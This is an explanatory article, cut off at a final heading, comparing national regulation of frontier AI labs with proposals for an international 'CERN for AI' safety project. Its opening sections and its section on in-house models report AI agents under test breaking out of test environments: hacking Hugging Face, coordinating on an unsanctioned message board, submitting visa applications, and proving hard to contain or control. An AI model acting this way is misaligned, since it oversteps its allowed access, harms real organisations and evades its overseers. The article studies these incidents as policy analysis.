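# National oversight of private AI labs and an international AI safety project: can they run together?

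## What national oversight and an international safety project are

National oversight and an international safety project are two broad ways for governments to act on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. National oversight means that a government regulates the private companies building AI systems in its territory. An international safety project is a body that several governments fund and run together to do AI safety research, test AI models, or build models with safety as the stated aim. People often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Both efforts need scarce specialists, computing power and ministerial attention, so it isn't obvious that a government can pursue both at once, or that it should.

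The question became pressing in the summer of 2026, when it emerged that AI models under test had entered real organisations' computer systems. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They coordinated on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. OpenAI's rival Anthropic disclosed three cases of its own on 30 July and a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four, a misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access. In another case, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most capable models, had switched on internet access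 deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs.

These cases count against leaving companies to test their own models unsupervised. They are a weaker argument for handing the tests to governments, since one of them happened at a government institute. They also show how much depends on records that only the company holds. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which staff found while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and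 willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. METR wants outsiders to be able to check such diagnoses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says this would include tracing misbehaviour back to particular training runs. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Who builds the models, and what a government can oversee

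Frontier models are AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached. Private companies build them, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. "Frontier developer" and "private lab" both mean a company that builds frontier models.

Cost is one reason governments oversee these companies instead of building the models themselves. *EU needs a CERN moment*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimates that a world-class developer would cost €30–35 billion over three years, about a third of the EU's seven-year research fund. A large state or a group of states could find that much money, so cost can't be the whole explanation. Another reason is that a newcomer starts behind. In a comment under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, its author says that a new public lab would trail the leaders by two or three generations of models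 unless the leaders paused. The author gives no calculation for this and drafted the comment with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The companies already have the staff, the chips and the models, and a government can put conditions on all three by law.

Those conditions can attach to four different objects: training, security, testing and release.

A rule on training applies before the model exists. It usually takes effect at a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a company has extra duties. A company planning a run above the threshold might have to notify the government or obtain a licence. Computation is a useful trigger because a company can estimate it in advance, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until training is over. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) shows how control over computing power could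 help to implement four arrangements, including both national regulation and a US-led partnership of allies.

Security rules cover two problems that are easy to confuse. One is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. An outsider who copies the weights has the model. The other is containment, which failed in the 2026 incidents. A model under test or in internal use should reach only the systems its operators intend.

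A government that wants AI models tested has to decide who examines them, for which dangers, with how much access, and what happens after a bad result. In the United States, this testing falls to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that the government's present capacity is insufficient for extreme risks and proposes a much larger "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities. So even overseeing companies, the cheaper option, requires a state to hire people the companies also want to hire.

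Release is the most visible object of oversight. A release gate is a rule that a model may not be sold or otherwise made available to the public until a test or an approval is complete. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's four incidents involved an internal research model and another involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so a release gate would have stopped neither. Existing laws, including the EU's AI Act, combine the four objects in different proportions, so two governments can both have "AI regulation" while controlling different things.

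### What CERN and the IAEA do

The debate about international bodies borrows two names from the nuclear age, and they stand for very different jobs.

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory near Geneva funded by its member states. Twelve countries set it up by a binding treaty in the early 1950s. According to *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in Science|Business, they pooled their resources because no European country could rival the United States or the Soviet Union in science alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) groups CERN with the International Space Station and the experimental fusion reactor ITER as projects whose fixed costs are too high for any university and for some countries. CERN's purpose is "nuclear research of a pure scientific and fundamental character",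 as quoted in Wright's 2023 course project on the analogy between CERN and AI. The analogy is loose here because an AI project, unlike CERN, would enter a market in which companies already own the biggest machines and sell what they produce.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issues nuclear safety standards, supports peer reviews and inspections, and coordinates help in emergencies. National governments write the standards into their own law and enforce them. The agency also checks compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. An "IAEA for AI" would therefore be an international agency that sets standards and checks compliance but builds no models. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* favours this kind of agency.

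An international body that tests models sits somewhat awkwardly between the two. Like the IAEA, it examines what others have built. But a testing institute reports what a model can do, while an agency must also establish whether a state or company has kept to an agreement, which it can do only if an agreement exists.

### Four things called a "CERN for AI"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed a CERN for AI at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to GCSP, a Geneva security policy centre. In 2023, in *A CERN for AI*, Marcus still supported the idea but now wanted a CERN for AI *safety*. GCSP lists two projects that have used the analogy: InvestAI, an EU scheme of public investment in European AI, and ICAIN, a network that Switzerland launched. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes ICAIN as a decentralised way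 for partners to share computing power, data and talent. On these descriptions, neither is a safety project in the sense defined above.

The Simon Institute, a policy organisation that works on AI governance, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that have used the label. It found that people meant four things by it:

- a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial labs
- an international AI safety institute that tests models
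- a way to make Europe competitive in computing power
- a joint project to build frontier models

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* summarises the institute's catalogue this way in the same comment drafted with Claude, so the institute's own wording may differ. The catalogue sorts projects partly by motive, but one new laboratory could serve both as a counterweight to commercial labs and as a boost for European computing. Sorting by what the body would do is more useful for judging whether a project can coexist with national oversight. This also gives four kinds, though not the same four.

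A safety research centre would study how to make AI systems reliable and hard to misuse, without trying to build the most capable model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) gives the fullest description of one, which it calls an "AI Safety Project". The project would have substantial computing power and engineering staff, recruit leading experts to work together, and get access to models through agreements with the leading developers. The paper models the project on CERN and ITER but adds that it need not be made up only of governments, since much of the expertise is in companies and civil society. Chatham House, the London policy institute, adds that such a project would need data centres, networks, and an organisation able to manage relations with commercial labs and states.

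A model-testing institute would evaluate AI models for several governments, as CAISI and the UK institute each do for one. It would need early access to models, and staff who know how to look for dangerous abilities, but it would not need to train models on the scale that a frontier developer does.

A new publicly funded lab would build models itself. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European lab to build AI systems that people can trust, and connects the proposal to a call by the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a multinational partnership can feasibly produce frontier models and that its members need the partnership to protect their sovereignty. Safety and sovereignty are separate aims, and a lab could achieve one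 without the other. Wright noted a similar problem in 2023, finding it unclear whether proposals for a CERN for AI were meant to promote safety or capabilities.

The last kind is a merger of the existing labs, or at least of their largest training runs, into a single project. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, sketches one such collaboration as a scenario for discussion, without fully defending it. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) summarises a proposal for one facility to host all frontier training runs. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* says that a merger combined with a pause would do more for safety than any other version, but that almost nobody argues for it openly and the heads of the companies would never agree. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a self-described work in progress, is unusually detailed for a plan on this scale.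 It includes a plain-English draft of a treaty for jointly developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost any mental work a person can).

### Four ways to combine the two efforts

Brundage asks whether any such project would consolidate AI development or complement what already exists, and in what order the steps should come. The answers to these two questions give four ways of combining a project with national oversight.

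The two can run *side by side*, each with its own staff and budget and neither dependent on the other. A European government could enforce the AI Act against companies while paying into a joint research centre. Sastry and colleagues describe an international project as an alternative to large corporate and national ones, which is close to this arrangement because an alternative leaves the others in place.

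The two can be *linked*, so that one supplies what the other needs. The research centre that Ho and colleagues describe depends on developers agreeing to provide their models. A national regulator could require them to do so by making access for the centre a condition of operating. The centre can also design tests for regulators to apply. Similarly, the IAEA writes international standards and leaves each state to enforce them.

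National oversight and an international project can come *in sequence*. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* calls for an international agreement on red lines (capabilities or actions that are banned outright) now and a body to verify it next. It cites the AI Act as a precedent because the EU passed the law before setting every technical threshold. Other orders are possible, such as national rules before any joint project, but any sequence depends on the later step being taken.

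Or *one could replace the other*. *We can prevent AI disaster*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, backs a plan called MAGIC, under which a single international lab would do the high-risk research and a global moratorium would forbid anyone else to train a model using more than a set amount of computation. National regulators would then have little frontier development to oversee. Someone would still have to enforce the moratorium, and within each country that would presumably be the national government. Its officials would look for forbidden training runs instead of supervising permitted ones.

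How an international project can be combined with national oversight depends on the kind of project. A research centre or a testing institute can run alongside national oversight, and gains a good deal from being linked to it. A full merger can't, because it would leave no private frontier labs to oversee. A new public lab is a harder case because it would itself be a frontier developer, with weights to protect and test environments to contain. The governments that own it would have to decide whether the rules they impose on private companies also apply to their own lab.

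## The case for putting national oversight of private labs first

Supporters of national oversight want governments to bind frontier developers by law now, whatever happens later with joint international projects. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a US advocacy group, made this demand in a September letter to Senate leaders, which more than a dozen other organisations also signed. They asked for safety standards that the government writes and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further. They were writing about American law and took no position on international projects. But they argued that companies shouldn't write their own safety rules and that the danger has already arrived, which favours starting with whichever institution can act soonest.

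### Why start with national law

A state can fine a company, demand its records and forbid it to sell a product. An international body has no comparable power over a company unless states give it some; the IAEA, for example, relies on national enforcement. On this view, a joint project can't do much until national regulators are working, and those regulators don't depend on the project.

Governments also hold knowledge that safety testers need. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* acknowledges that no private company can replicate the US government's classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, or expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. Someone testing whether a model would help build a chemical weapon has to know what usually stops people from building one, and much of that is secret. Governments are reluctant to share such secrets,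 so a multinational institute would probably know less than the best-informed national agency.

There are also few companies to oversee. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so Congress, or even the California legislature, can regulate the leading developers without another government's agreement. A treaty among forty countries would mostly add countries with no frontier developer to regulate.

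Finally, national measures can start before diplomats reach an agreement. In June 2026, US officials took 24 days to go from an executive order to deciding who could use a new OpenAI model. They acted without a statute, which helps explain both the speed and most of the complaints that followed.

### How Washington came to approve models without a licensing law

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the Trump administration's change of position on AI to that announcement. Officials had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and trying to override state safety laws. Now they wanted to review models before their public release, but the government had no legal authority to require this, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers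 mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary way for developers of "covered frontier models" to give the government a 30-day window before release. Officials would use classified benchmarking to decide which models counted. The order expressly prohibited mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, as the law firm Jenner & Block explained in *New AI Executive Order*.

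Within weeks the government was approving releases anyway. *美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, describes how this worked for Anthropic. Officials abruptly halted two of its models, Mythos 5 and the general-purpose Fable 5. They then let the company restore Mythos 5 for some cyber-defence organisations and critical infrastructure operators while talks about Fable 5 continued.

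The Commerce Department used export controls. It treated access to the models as a controlled technology and required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. US export law has long treated transferring controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's country. For a company with foreign staff and an online product, such an order is close to a ban on release.

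OpenAI had an easier time. It first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, puts the number of vetted partners at about 20. By 8 July the Commerce Department had cleared the model for wide release. Ten days later, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

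In early August the administration agreed on a framework for these reviews with the large AI companies but declined to publish it. Nolan (2026) found that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

This is good evidence that a determined government can hold back a frontier model within weeks. It is also evidence that using this power without published rules causes problems, because a company can't know in advance which test result will satisfy officials. Huxiu points out that developers earn much of a model's revenue soon after release, so an unpredictable delay is expensive. It adds that tight limits can leave only a few approved organisations with the best defensive tools.

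Favouritism is also possible. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, warns that an administration able to block a lab's revenue can extract concessions. Huxiu attributes the unequal treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI to a dispute of this kind. It says Anthropic insisted on a final veto over how customers use its models and refused to support fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while OpenAI cooperated. Huxiu may be wrong, but outsiders can't check because the standard is secret. Supporters of legislation conclude that Congress should define the power in law, with criteria that companies can meet and courts can review.

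### The September accord and the December deadline

The White House next turned to promises from AI companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general.

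The signers promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether those models behave as intended. They also promised outside evaluation and an independent board committee to review progress. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball treats the pact as a stopgap for federal legislation, which the president continued to oppose. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the agreement in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation that left other questions open.

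Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to deal with the companies. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. An incident prompted its first action within days. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications.

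The task force's leaders warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate late notification or inadequate correction of such incidents. One of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for labs to report breaches and other problems early. On 15 October the group adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

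The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out what each company agreed to do:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, put minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

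The pledges remain voluntary. The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it had reached a conclusion about any of its models.

Much will depend on the terms of the contracts, because each company hires its own auditor. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questioned in October whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation of its models would produce meaningful oversight. An auditor who can't choose what to examine, or can't publish a bad result, adds little to what the company already knows. The signatories of the September letter to the Senate raised the same problem before the accord existed, arguing that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow.

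Still, the timetable has some value for the national approach. It gives six large developers a reason to find auditors and write internal standards, and a later statute could make both compulsory. It also creates an easy test, since by early January anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor.

### Three bills in Congress

In early June, members of the House published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject.

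The Senate was slower. In September its negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a separate framework that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

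At the start of December, Congress had three serious proposals to consider: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and which requirements a company must meet.

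| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Who can block a release | The federal government | The federal government, by refusing the approval that a release needs | The Commerce Secretary |
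| What a company must satisfy | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | A licensing process | Safety standards that the government sets |
| State laws | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive |

The MONITOR Act would in effect give the administration's informal approvals a legal basis. Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, including break-ins like those of summer 2026. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. CAISI could use those powers to stop a company from fully automating its AI research.

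The main practical disagreement is whether private or government testers should evaluate models. Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, argued in a statement on the original FRONTIER Act, available on Capitol Releases, that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology but a competitive market of verifiers can. He supports this only if verifiers are held accountable for real-world outcomes. Without that accountability, a company would prefer the verifier most likely to pass its model.

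The Institute for Security and Technology raises a different doubt about private assessors in its critique of OpenAI's blueprint, which also assumes them. It argues that with about five labs to examine, government assessment could be faster and more independent than creating an industry of assessors. This seems right for now, because a market needs many buyers before competition does much good, and here the buyers are the few labs being examined.

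Unlike the earlier proposals, none of the three December proposals would displace a stronger state law. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Bullock called that draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the override made it worse than no law. The Senate's September draft also had an override.

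That change removes one objection, but it doesn't produce a majority. The SAFE AI Act is the only bill with sponsors from both parties, and only one of them is a Republican. Obernolte, who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, hasn't formally signed on to the revised version. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump still opposes federal legislation.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take effect only 18 months after passage, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. So the claim that law is quick holds for executive action and emergency powers, but a full regulatory system is quick only compared with a treaty, which is slow.

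### What California, the EU, the UK and China can enforce

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

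The EU's AI Act imposes more duties. A developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train has to evaluate the model, reduce any large-scale risks it poses, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It doesn't license models in advance, so a company can release a model before the Commission has reviewed it.

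The UK relies mainly on expertise. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies, but it cannot block a release. Tom's Hardware cites a judgement that both the UK and the EU had moved further than the United States on pre-release evaluation, though that was before Washington's approvals began.

China has the firmest control over release. It began with a light registration scheme and safety reviews after deployment. According to the James Madison Institute, registration turned into licensing when regulators started withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its fit with "core socialist values". The institute presents this as a warning to Washington. It is also evidence that national oversight doesn't automatically mean oversight for safety, since a government can use the same approval process to control what a model says.

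Of these systems, only China's and Washington's informal one routinely stop a model before public release. The others have published safety frameworks in common. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging around requiring companies to adopt and publish one. This matters for the ordering question because it suggests that national rules can grow more alike without a treaty, though so far they have converged mostly on disclosure.

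### The industry's rival plan

Some company leaders accept that someone should check their models but want the industry to run the checks. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Its proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

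The three companies' plans differ. Hassabis wants testing that can adapt as models change. Altman's company had already published its June blueprint, which combines private assessors with a federal release gate and legal liability for severe harm. This combination is closer to regulation than "self-regulation" suggests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pressed hardest for companies to slow development together, and Anthropic has opened its models to some outside evaluation.

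The best argument for an industry body is that the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. Such a body could change a test in weeks, pay higher salaries than a government can, and start without waiting for Congress. Trump made a cruder version of this argument after the September meeting, saying it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models.

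FINRA is a poor model for a voluntary body, however. It is a private organisation funded by its members, but US law obliges brokers who deal with the public to join, and it can fine them or bar them from the trade. A government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overrule its decisions. Without compulsory membership and a public supervisor, an industry body would be a trade association with a testing programme, and a company that disliked a result could leave. Congress would have to pass a law to reproduce the features that make FINRA effective, and the industry plan would then be a form of national oversight.

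The companies' record also counts against leaving them in charge. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives had called for faster testing. The staff who could see the problem lacked the power to stop the work, and an industry body would need the power to stop work at the companies that fund it.

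Antitrust law is a further obstacle, because competitors who agree to restrict what they produce may break it, even if their motive is safety. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

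Which of them is right probably depends on the subject of the talks. Companies that share a method for testing whether a model can build a weapon face less legal risk than companies that agree to delay a product. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since moved towards the riskier kind of agreement. In late November they proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

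A public regulator would avoid much of this difficulty. If the government orders every developer to pass the same test or respect the same limit, the companies are obeying a law and have made no agreement with each other. For firms that want to slow down but fear losing ground, this may be the most practical reason to support national oversight.

### Where the national approach is weakest

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a release gate binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. Tom's Hardware cites reporting that the Trump administration had sidelined the centre. Money alone may not give CAISI the capacity it needs. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. METR also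 estimates that a full investigation of one incident could take weeks or months, so it might not be finished within a 30-day window.

The usual reply is that only about five labs matter and the government already has relevant experts in its security agencies. Officials also reviewed GPT-5.6 and cleared it within weeks. A short review can answer a narrow question, such as whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack, but it is much harder to establish in the same time that a model won't misbehave in circumstances nobody has thought to test. Such reviews will therefore work better against known dangerous abilities than against the kind of conduct that caused the 2026 incidents.

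Industry influence is harder to measure. The large companies helped shape the August framework, signed the accord beside the president and will choose their own auditors. Evaluators who want a career in AI have few employers to choose from besides these companies. Government testers embedded in a company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would see more than outsiders do, but they would work alongside the people they are supposed to check.

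Liability is the most promising counterweight, because an injured party can sue whether or not a regulator is doing its job. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. The Institute for Security and Technology cautions that OpenAI's blueprint states liability as a single principle without drafting a workable standard. Liability also can't be the main defence against the largest dangers, because courts are slow and a catastrophe could leave no one alive to claim compensation.

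National law also stops at the border. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that Washington's limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models. Governments may also compete to offer looser rules. A US regulator can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and Huxiu notes that what only the best models can do today may appear within months in smaller, cheaper models that anyone can download.

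A large market extends a state's reach. The EU can impose conditions on American companies because they want European customers, and the United States can restrict the export of its own models. Both tools work on companies that want something from the regulating state. They do little about a developer that sells only in its own country or releases its model for free. National oversight of the leading labs can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, which is valuable if somebody uses the time to prepare defences. It can't prevent the spread by itself, so the case for starting with national oversight is much stronger than any case for relying on it alone.

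### Models that never leave the company

The most serious gap opened in late 2026. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models are safe to release. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and the stronger models were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

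A release gate doesn't restrict a model that a company keeps in-house, and a tougher gate could make the problem worse by giving the company more reason to keep its best model there. An in-house model can still write code and help to build its successor. Anthropic said in response to the report that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The 2026 break-ins support this, since one of them involved an internal research model.

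Supporters of national oversight reply that governments can regulate use instead of release. The September letter to the Senate asked for models to be examined before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before either kind of deployment. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. On paper, the controls in the September accord also apply inside the companies.

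A regulator also needs to know how much of a lab's research its models are doing, because that affects how quickly the next model will arrive. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Requiring this disclosure would cost little and would give officials an early sign that a company was automating its research, but it would depend on the company reporting honestly and completely.

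An emergency order can halt a dangerous internal model only if the Commerce Secretary knows that the model exists and what it has done. Anthropic's first search of its own records missed an incident, even though the company was searching in good faith. Inspectors inside the labs with access to the logs would reduce the government's reliance on such searches, but under the SAFE AI Act's timetable they might not be in place until the middle of 2028.

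## The case for a joint international AI project

A regulator with inspectors inside every lab could order a company to fix a dangerous model, but the company might not know how. Supporters of a joint international project therefore want several governments to pay together for research into how to make models safe, and to share the results. They also hope that countries working on one project will have less reason to race each other.

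In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) argues that research should take priority over regulation while AI is at an early stage, and that an international research body has the best chance of detecting the risks. This position was easier to defend in 2024 than after the break-ins of 2026, because research takes years and a company with a badly isolated test environment needs to be told now to fix it. None of the three plans described below asks governments to delay regulation.

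### Why governments might pool safety research

Safety research is partly a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it. If one company finds a way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, every developer can adopt the method. The company that paid for the research gets only a small share of the benefit, so it has reason to do less than the world needs. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* gives this underinvestment as a reason for a jointly funded project. Governments have the same problem, because one country's research also protects the others, and each can hope that another will pay.

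Companies fund safety work that their customers notice, such as making a model follow instructions reliably. The funding shortfall is probably largest for work to prevent rare disasters, most of whose victims would be neither customers nor shareholders.

Pooling could also put scarce experts where they matter most. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, points out that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one company now, which may not be the one with the most capable model.

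The rest of the case concerns racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A race therefore favours the developers who take the least care. It also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Officials who fear falling behind a rival might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

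*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mathematically models two players who must decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy wins nearly everything, but faster deployment raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Suppose each player would lose D in a disaster. A player that fully accounts for its own loss weighs the prize against D, but the two players together would lose 2D. Each player therefore deploys earlier than a planner acting for both would.

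Two remedies follow from the model. Sharing the prize makes being first less valuable, and legal liability makes unsafe deployment more expensive. A joint project is one way to share the prize, while liability is mostly a matter for national law, so the result gives some support to doing both. The model also implies that a joint project eases a race only if the racing parties join it, because the leaders have as much reason to hurry as before if only others agree to share a prize.

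Governments will join a shared project only if they think winning alone isn't worth much more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers, and that racing would increase the risk of nuclear instability and undermine safety research. They conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest. This conclusion depends heavily on their doubt about the winner's advantage, because an official who expects the winner to dominate may see the same dangers and still choose to race.

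### Three plans for a joint project

Proposals differ most over whether the project should build frontier models and what should happen to the companies that already do. The table compares three of the more developed plans.

| | AI Safety Project | Bridge-power lab | Merged frontier project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed in | *International Institutions for Advanced AI* | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's blueprint | Brundage's plan |
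| Aim | Safety research only | Frontier models under the members' control | The most capable AI, built securely and safely |
| First members | US and UK governments, leading labs, civil society | Mid-sized AI powers outside the US and China | The US, close allies and countries that make chips or chip equipment |
| Funding | Joint contributions, with no budget given | Money, chips, data or staff, with benefits to match | Computing power that companies and countries add in rounds |
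| Decisions | Strong scientific leadership, with no voting rules given | Appointed managers under member oversight | Wide consent for the biggest decisions |
| Private labs | Partners that supply models | Foreign labs are rivals, and domestic firms build on the lab's models | Participants |

### A centre that does only research

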